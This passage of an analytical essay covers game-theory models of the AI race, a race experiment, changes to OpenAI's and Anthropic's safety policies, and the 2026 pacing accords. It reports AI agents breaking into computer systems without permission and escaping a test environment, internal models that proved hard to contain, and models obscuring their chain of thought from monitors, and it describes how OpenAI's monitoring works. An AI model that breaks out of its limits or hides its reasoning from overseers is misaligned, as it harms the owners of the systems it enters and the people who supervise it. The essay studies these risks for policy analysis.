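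In the model, extra speed from any other cause also counts as an effect of the prize, whether a founder badly wants to see AGI or a company must grow quickly to pay for its data centres. The model therefore can't show how much of a real developer's pace comes from its rivals and how much comes from the AGI goal.

The fit also fails for some plausible inputs. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to push developers past the 50% share without the prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%, though those questions didn't assume a fast takeoff. The fit fails too if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

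The developers' payoff also omits revenue. In the row with four racing developers, research takes 95% of compute and safety takes 5%, leaving none to serve customers. A real company that did this would have no income, and Anthropic, for example, has to keep growing its sales to meet its commitments. The model is more useful for showing the direction of each effect than its size.

### One careful developer

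Gan finds that if only one of the three developers adopts the research share of the common rule, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same share would achieve if all three had to adopt it.

That result gives some support to Anthropic's position that it will slow its research only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. By the model's formulas, a developer that held back alone would arrive about four years after its rivals and have roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize. Its restraint would still lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. That reduction is small compared with what a common rule would achieve, but few other decisions by a single company could reduce the risk as much.

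Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about restraint by one firm. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, they model how firms divide their resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they find that if one company credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

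Whether rivals respond this way probably depends on what they stand to win. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of each company's business, and they speed up if it is worth less. At exactly three times, the model's baseline, they don't respond. Nobody knows the real ratio, so a developer considering a small slowdown can't predict from theory even whether its rivals will slow down or speed up.

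### Full publication and the White House Accord

In this model, the three developers would also slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule if they all published every capability finding immediately, even with no limit on research. Nobody could get ahead, so speeding up would no longer help a developer win the prize. Each developer's research would also advance the other two's models, so speeding up would raise the whole industry's danger and bring forward everyone's arrival in the same proportion. Each developer would therefore face the same trade-off between danger and earlier arrival as under a common rule.

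In practice, companies fall well short of full publication. A company that delays publishing keeps its head start during the delay, and it still benefits from keeping other research secret. DeepSeek releases its models openly, but its largest rivals don't do the same. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors and people who want to misuse them, and the theoretical model includes neither group. Assuming full publication helps show what causes the race, but it is a poor way to predict what would happen if one more company released its methods.

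Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The Accord doesn't limit research shares, so in the model each developer still gains as much from speeding up as before, and the race continues at the same pace. This conclusion follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, since only a change in the developers' gains and losses can slow them.

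The estimate of what audits could achieve is more informative. If audits led every developer to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing developers would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule, the same safety share would bring it down to 4.1%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, developers would speed up, which would cancel 26% to 34% of the benefit. The first result again leaves nothing for serving customers, so it probably exaggerates how much research a company could add. Gan doesn't estimate how well the audits themselves would work.

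### When pacing can last

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it, so none can slow down in the hope that others will follow, or speed up after catching a rival cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm's capability exceeds the level safety research has reached. If either firm goes beyond that level, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Pacing here means advancing at speed g, so that capability stays level with safety research.

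A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. What the firms do depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

The factor 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gets by racing instead of pacing. The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profit when both firms race, and the upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up if it slows down alone.

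If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms race, because they do better when both race than when both pace. Above the upper cutoff, they do not race permanently, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are each an equilibrium, meaning neither firm can do better by changing its own plan while the other keeps to its plan. Both firms would be better off pacing, but each paces only if it expects the other to respond.

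Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. By their measure, a firm with a small lead over a racing rival would earn 0.3396 if it slowed down until the rival caught up and 0.3448 if it kept racing. Racing earns only 1.5% more, but that is enough to keep both firms racing towards a disaster they would rather avoid.

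Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If the hazard above the safety level is constant and g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so some hazards that were too low to prevent racing are now high enough to prevent it. Firms give up less by pacing when safety research keeps up, so they have less to gain by breaking away. This reason to fund safety research doesn't depend on any developer's good intentions.

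Secrecy has the opposite effect. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that races in secret during the delay gains a lead before its rival can respond. When the hazard lies between the cutoffs, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators who see unreleased models, such as METR, could in effect shorten the delay, but only if they told rivals enough about what they saw. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence in October. The Accord's audits could help in the same way, but the Accord doesn't require the companies to publish the results.

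This nearly reverses Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. The teams in their model act only once, so seeing a close rival only gives them a reason to gamble. Firms that meet repeatedly can use what they see to reward restraint and respond to cheating. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so repeated interaction is the more realistic assumption for now. It would become less realistic if a developer came to believe that its next model would decide the outcome.

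### Trust, and waiting for the other to stop

Some executives have described a situation much like the middle case. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum that January. Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

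In this earlier model, a firm that stops can never start again, and the danger comes only from developing the technology further. When the firms observe each other perfectly, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will stop too. If a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, both may race forever, because a firm that stopped would fall behind long before its rival responded.

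Trust matters as well as speed of detection. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be one that never stops. When that suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are willing to stop. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster.

Better monitoring can also backfire at intermediate levels of trust. A firm that will learn quickly of a rival's decision can wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. The problem disappears once detection is fast enough. A partial inspection system might therefore do less good than its designers expect.

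### The "suicide region"

Many people assume that a large enough disaster would deter anyone from causing it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. The players are two states or similar powers, and each can be first to deploy AGI. V is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, D is the cost of a disaster, I is the cost of deployment, and S is the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second. The payoffs are

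first: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

second: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares going first with going second. The player therefore deploys once V exceeds I ÷ [(1 − 2S) × π], however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value only once V exceeds [I + (1 − π) × D] ÷ [(1 − S) × π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because a player there deploys despite expecting a loss.

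Suppose that the winner takes everything, AGI is safe half the time, deployment costs 1 and a disaster costs 100. A player will deploy once AGI is worth 2, though it would have to be worth 102 to justify the risk. If a disaster costs 1,000, AGI would have to be worth 1,002 to justify the risk, but players will still deploy once it is worth 2. Greater danger therefore doesn't slow anyone down, and it widens the range of values at which players deploy even though the risk isn't justified.

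The cancellation depends on the second line, which assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys at once with the same chance of disaster, so waiting protects nobody. If the other player might also wait, there is a third outcome in which neither has deployed and safety research continues, and the size of the disaster matters again. Tan defends the assumption for the end of a race, when a player takes the rival's deployment for granted. Tan also acknowledges other researchers' finding that, before a race begins, a large enough potential disaster can make mutual restraint stable.

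The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* do respond to greater danger, because the leader can limit it by pausing. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts. A pause would gain much more time if the developer pausing had a clear lead than if it were one of three evenly matched developers. Tan's assumption comes closer to describing the second case.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar result for companies. In their model, firms race when the market is above a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms.

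Tan also considers players who each believe they are more careful than the other. Such a player has an extra reason to go first, worth D multiplied by the difference between its own chance of safe deployment and its rival's, so it wants to hurry more when the danger is greater. Anthropic's case for competing follows this reasoning, and Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of it. They can't all be right about being the most careful, but the effect only requires that they believe it.

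One remedy is to share the prize, but in the example above, whoever came second would have to receive about 49.5% of the value before the suicide region closed. The other is to make whoever deploys unsafe AGI liable for the harm. Liability might deter a company beforehand, but nobody could collect damages if the harm were extinction.

### An experiment with paid participants

The models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them up and asked each to play a company in a technology race. They recruited 471 participants and analysed data from 338.

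In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more right away. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each one that followed. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

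Each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The risk equalled the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round | Expected points if both always choose safe | Expected points if both always choose unsafe |
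|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

The last two columns assume a race of nine rounds, the expected length. At a maximum risk of 90%, two consistently safe players would do far better than two consistently unsafe ones, yet participants chose unsafe development more than half the time. Unsafe development is tempting because a single unsafe choice in nine rounds wins the entire prize against a rival who always plays safe, with a 10% risk of losing it.

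Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. They expected participants to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the difference was negligible (Cohen's d = −0.03, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect). Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, played less safely than the other two, with effects of 0.34 and 0.32.

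The finding in the title is weaker than the title suggests, and it comes from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing these results. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%. That estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out participants' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimated odds of an unsafe choice were instead 16% to 19% lower for each step behind.

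The rival's last move was a better predictor in these later analyses. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a participant would do so were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on which other factors the analysis included. But in the preregistered analysis, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that the link may not be causal, because each player's choices depend on everything that happened earlier in the race. The evidence that people match a rival's risks is still somewhat stronger than the evidence that they panic when behind.

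Even a short game with little at stake can reveal that paid participants tend to match a rival. People in companies may do the same, and OpenAI's rush to release ChatGPT on hearing of Anthropic's chatbot looks like a similar response. But a company's decision can take months and involve boards, investors and engineers, who may restrain each other or push each other on. Participants in the game also saw each other's safety choices after every round, which developers can't do.

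The experiment also leaves out the feature that matters most in the models, the hazard externality. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so there was no shared catastrophe. Every participant also had a rival, so measuring the effect of racing itself would require a comparison group that developed the same technology alone.

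## The slowdown of summer 2026 and the attempts to bind every developer

Participants in the race experiment tended to match a rival's risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have written something similar into their safety policies, so how cautious each company has promised to be depends partly on what its competitors do.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs at two levels of dangerous capability. A model with High capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could create new ways of causing such harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it.

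In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* under which it "may adjust [its] requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The framework requires OpenAI to first confirm rigorously what the rival has done. OpenAI must also judge that weaker safeguards would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to back this up.

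OpenAI reasons that a rival's careless release limits how much its own safeguards can achieve, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon would use the unprotected model. That is a fair argument about misuse, since a criminal needs only one source of help. It works badly for a model that causes harm on its own initiative, because a second uncontrolled system adds to the danger from the first. The clause covers both cases, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether the overall risk had increased.

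The clause drew criticism within a day, Fortune (2025) reported. One problem is that if several companies adopted it, the least careful developer could end up setting the standard. Each company could lower its safeguards until they were only slightly better than the worst company's, as long as it judged that this added little risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also takes rivals into account in ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, when it considers the risk from models that other companies have already released.

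Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it withdrew its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this commitment was part of the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. By the time a slower laboratory study was finished, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, because politicians were prioritising competitiveness and growth. Third, some safeguards might be impossible for one company to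 build. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. One of its executives told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

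Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes regular risk reports, some of which outsiders must review, and a list of nonbinding safety goals that it grades itself on. It has retained a few promises about delay, which apply to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
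|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
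| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific promise |

The last row describes a situation that Anthropic thinks is likely enough to prepare for. It told investors that it might soon have a model of this kind, and its lead over OpenAI and Google is narrow, so neither promise to delay is likely to apply. Anthropic added in April that it might also pause in other circumstances. It writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to its managers.

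The old promise was weaker than it looked, though, because Anthropic had left the safeguards for its higher danger levels largely undefined and could have kept its word by defining them leniently. The company says it rejected that option because lenient definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose. Admitting that it might not stop was more honest, but outsiders lost a commitment they could have held the company to.

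### OpenAI's pause in July and August

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had broken into computer systems without permission. It paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it made its research environments more secure and extended its monitoring. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume.

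OpenAI announced a second restriction on 7 August. It said it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. It would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Researchers had to move their work with Astra to more secure environments, and much of it stopped in the meantime.

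OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it tried smaller ones. Automated monitors now had to watch all RL and testing in which its more capable models used tools. Staff were expected to pause the activity if a monitor raised the most serious kind of alarm and they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models. Unlike a two-week pause, this extra compute use continues for as long as the monitoring does.

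The new rules also came late. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Eleven days after warning that Astra might already have reached that level, the company was still writing about how it would revise the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given any model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within days, less than four weeks after first restricting it.

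OpenAI gave up research time for the pause, though no law required it to, and it didn't invoke the clause about rivals in its August account. The formal models predict that one developer slowing down alone will achieve much less than a common rule, but they don't rule it out. Still, OpenAI acted only after harm had occurred. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the first break-ins.

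OpenAI held back again on 28 September, when it halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing sometimes meant "not training a model", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He also said OpenAI would postpone its share listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Postponing the listing gave the company more freedom to delay products, but it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who would want a return too.

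### Where the chips went

OpenAI published data on how its researchers used their chips once they could no longer use them freely for Astra. In the week after 7 August, the chips assigned to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to RL on other models rose by 17.2%. According to OpenAI, the rise offset about 85% of the fall.

A rise of 17.2% can offset most of a fall of 59.2% only if the other models started with many more chips. Writing A for Astra's allocation before the restriction and B for that of all the other models,

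0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

The other models together therefore had roughly three times as many chips as Astra. If Astra's original allocation counts as 100, the figures look like this:

| RL workloads in OpenAI's analysis | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 | −59.2% |
| All other models | 293 | 343 | +17.2% |
| Total | 393 | 384 | −2.3% |

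Astra's share fell from about a quarter of the total to a little over a tenth, while the total hardly changed. OpenAI's researchers confirmed informally that they had found other uses for the chips. The company concludes that compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when new controls arrive.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that the data measure what a restriction achieves "inside one company that wanted it to work". That is a little unfair, because the restriction was meant to keep a model with dangerous hacking abilities in secure surroundings, and moving researchers to other models served that purpose. But much of what researchers learn about training one model helps them train the next, so the restriction probably slowed OpenAI's research overall much less than it slowed work on Astra.

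The data cover a single week and only some of OpenAI's RL work. The starting point was also unusual, because most of the Astra experiments between 20 July and 6 August tested safety and security improvements. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the redirected compute went to making models more capable, and some of it may have gone to safety research.

In its first response, on 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the software service that its training runs depended on, and RL compute fell sharply while teams adapted. The shutdown reduced the total because every project needed the service, whereas restricting one model mainly moved work elsewhere. Slowing a developer down would therefore require limiting its research as a whole, for example by capping its research share. Even then, the developer could move work to a subsidiary or a partner unless the cap covered them too.

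### Calls to slow everyone down

During OpenAI's RL pause, employees of several frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier". The statement appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki signed it.

The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they don't ask for a pause. Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* says they want governments to be able to slow development if it becomes necessary. Developing the tools first makes sense, because a government that imposed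 a limit today would have trouble checking whether a foreign developer was obeying it. Asking for tools first also makes the statement easy to sign, because no signer's employer has to change anything yet.

Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. He told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In game theory, a prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which two players would both be better off cooperating, but each does better individually by defecting.

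In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz distinguishes having the option to slow down from using it. Until the July break-in he would have opposed forcing developers to slow, because the tools were poor and it was too early. He did favour moving resources into safety and alignment, which he thought would benefit each company even if its rivals did nothing. If he is right about that, developers have been neglecting work in their own interest, and competition can't be the whole reason.

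Some politicians wanted the companies to act without waiting for Washington. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They thought a coordinated slowdown was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Two days later, Pachocki went further than the employees' statement. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wants developers to slow down voluntarily until shared "safety bars" bind all of them. These are standards a company must meet before it may train a more capable model, and auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce them.

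Pachocki's reason for urgency is that OpenAI's main way of checking a reasoning model is, by his account, becoming less reliable. The company reads the chain of thought the model writes before answering. It avoids training the model on whether that text looks good, so that training doesn't directly reward hiding anything in it. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. A developer that can no longer see what its models are planning has a reason to slow down even if it has no rivals.

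### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

President Trump responded to the summer's incidents by letting the companies police themselves. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Under the one-page agreement, each company is to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to assess whether they work, and have a board committee evaluate the auditor's reports. The signers added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

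Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. He proposed a committee of about ten people to oversee it. Several companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. The auditor's task is limited to checking whether a company's controls work as designed, so a company with weak controls could pass its audit.

According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told the Associated Press that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that lead developers to make unsafe decisions. The Accord does nothing to change those dynamics. Earlier that day, Trump had promised never to "stifle" the technology's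 growth.

President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, added governments to the list of signers. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported the details in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signers promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. Quick alerts about a break-in like July's could let rivals check their own systems for the same weakness. But "where appropriate" leaves a developer room to refuse a test, and the Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

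| | Pacing the Frontier | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 28 July | 29 September | 9 November |
| Who signed | More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers | Trump and the leaders of six companies | Six countries and ten companies |
| What it asks for | Government help in developing tools for slowing down | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | Outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about incidents |
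| Notable absences | Governments | Any other government | The United States, China, Google, Meta |
| Limit on development speed | None | None | None |

OpenAI has since proposed something closer to a common rule. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Altman and Brockman want limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with a series of thresholds. At each threshold, every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. Pretraining loss and other tests would help determine when a model had reached a threshold. The first check would assess how well people can monitor the model.

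Given what Pachocki wrote about monitoring, OpenAI might find that first check hard to pass, which is a point in the proposal's favour. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the threshold lies or what a developer would have to do to pass. Loss is also an imperfect trigger, because it misses the gains from RL. A developer near the threshold could stop improving its pretraining and put the compute into RL instead, much as OpenAI's researchers moved from Astra to other models.

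### The antitrust problem

If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed among themselves to halve their research shares, they might be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a deal between competitors to limit output as one of the clearest violations. A limit on research isn't quite the same, so a court might weigh its benefits against its harms before ruling against it. The companies would still risk private lawsuits for three times the damage they caused.

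Safety would be a difficult antitrust defence for developers that agreed to slow down. In 1978 a society of professional engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had forbidden its members to compete on price because such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court ruled that a defendant can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

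Antitrust law restricts agreements, so a company may decide on its own to slow down, even after watching a rival do so. OpenAI needed nobody's permission for its pause in July. The voluntary slowdowns that Pachocki hopes for are also lawful if each company decides for itself, but a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" is riskier because the companies would have to negotiate it. The state lawmakers' letter wouldn't protect them, because a state can shield competitors from federal antitrust law only if it adopts a clear policy of replacing competition and actively supervises what they do.

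Competitors are also allowed to lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. AI companies therefore take less legal risk by asking Washington for a slowdown than by arranging one themselves, which may be part of why they address so many of their appeals to governments.

To reduce their antitrust risk, the companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge their plan. This is quick, but it doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and the department can change its mind. The Defense Production Act offers more protection because it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Federal officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Congress could also pass an antitrust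 exemption for AI safety.

The most direct remedy is for the government to set the limit. Companies that obey a law don't need an agreement with each other, and a law would also bind a developer that had refused to join one. Anthropic prefers something like this, and recommends that outside bodies govern all the relevant developers and that countries harmonise their standards.

All of these remedies depend on officials who want AI development to slow down, or at least don't mind if it does, so a cautious company can't secure them through better legal work alone.

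### China, and the suspicion of self-interest

Trump has described AI as a contest between the United States and China with no "second place". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also cites China as a reason not to slow down. If American developers slowed and Chinese ones did not, the United States could lose its lead and the world would be little safer.

The strength of this argument depends on the size of the American lead. If American developers were six months ahead and their Chinese rivals kept up their pace, a three-month pause would halve the lead and a one-year pause would put China in front. But an American pause would probably slow Chinese companies somewhat, because they learn from American models, partly by training their own models on those models' answers. DeepSeek would also still be short of chips.

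The objection applies to a slowdown by the United States alone. "Pacing the Frontier" asks for an international effort, and Willison notes that Amodei, who signed it, has also warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's. But an international limit requires China to agree and both sides to trust the inspections. In September the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump then said he hadn't wanted to do more, "because we're leading". Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, a developer with a clear lead is in a position to wait.

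Trump and Xi met again in November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported, but no written statement from the talks included this. Even if both governments kept to the agreement, it would not limit how fast their companies train new models.

The writer Cory Doctorow objects for a different reason, arguing that the industry's leaders are seeking shelter from competition. The leaders would gain from a rule that slowed every developer equally, because it would help preserve the current ranking and let them earn money from existing models for longer before replacing them. Google could also afford expensive audits more easily than a company with fifty employees.

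But whether a rule protects the leaders depends on its design. A capability threshold, such as the one OpenAI proposes, would stop the most advanced developer first and give the others time to catch up. An equal cap on research shares would do more to protect whoever was already ahead. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

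Doctorow's suspicion is a good reason to examine the details of any rule that the companies help to write, but a weaker reason to dismiss their warnings, because a company can want less competition and also be right that its models are dangerous. OpenAI restricted Astra before any rival had to do the same, which would be an odd choice if it wanted protection from competition.

### Models too dangerous to release

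By late November the argument had moved to unreleased models. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

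Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would stop criminals from using them, and rivals would learn less about what was possible. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. July's events support this, since OpenAI itself was running the agents when they broke out of its test environment. OpenAI's rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development is based on the same concern.

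A developer that released nothing could still use its best internal model to do the research for the next one, while customers, regulators and competitors saw only older products. This would look like a slowdown from outside, even if research were speeding up. Rivals that suspected this would have little reason to slow down themselves.

Money limits how long a company could withhold a model from customers. A withheld model brings in no revenue directly, and Anthropic has hundreds of billions of dollars in compute commitments to meet. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. Neither company gave a date or a condition for doing so.

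In December the two companies did act together on a narrower danger. They had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects digital messages and payments, and told the government. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

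Cooperation was easier here than it would be for AI research in general, because the danger was specific, the government was already involved, and keeping the results private did not cost either company much revenue. Even so, the statement did not announce the pause that the agency had reportedly requested.
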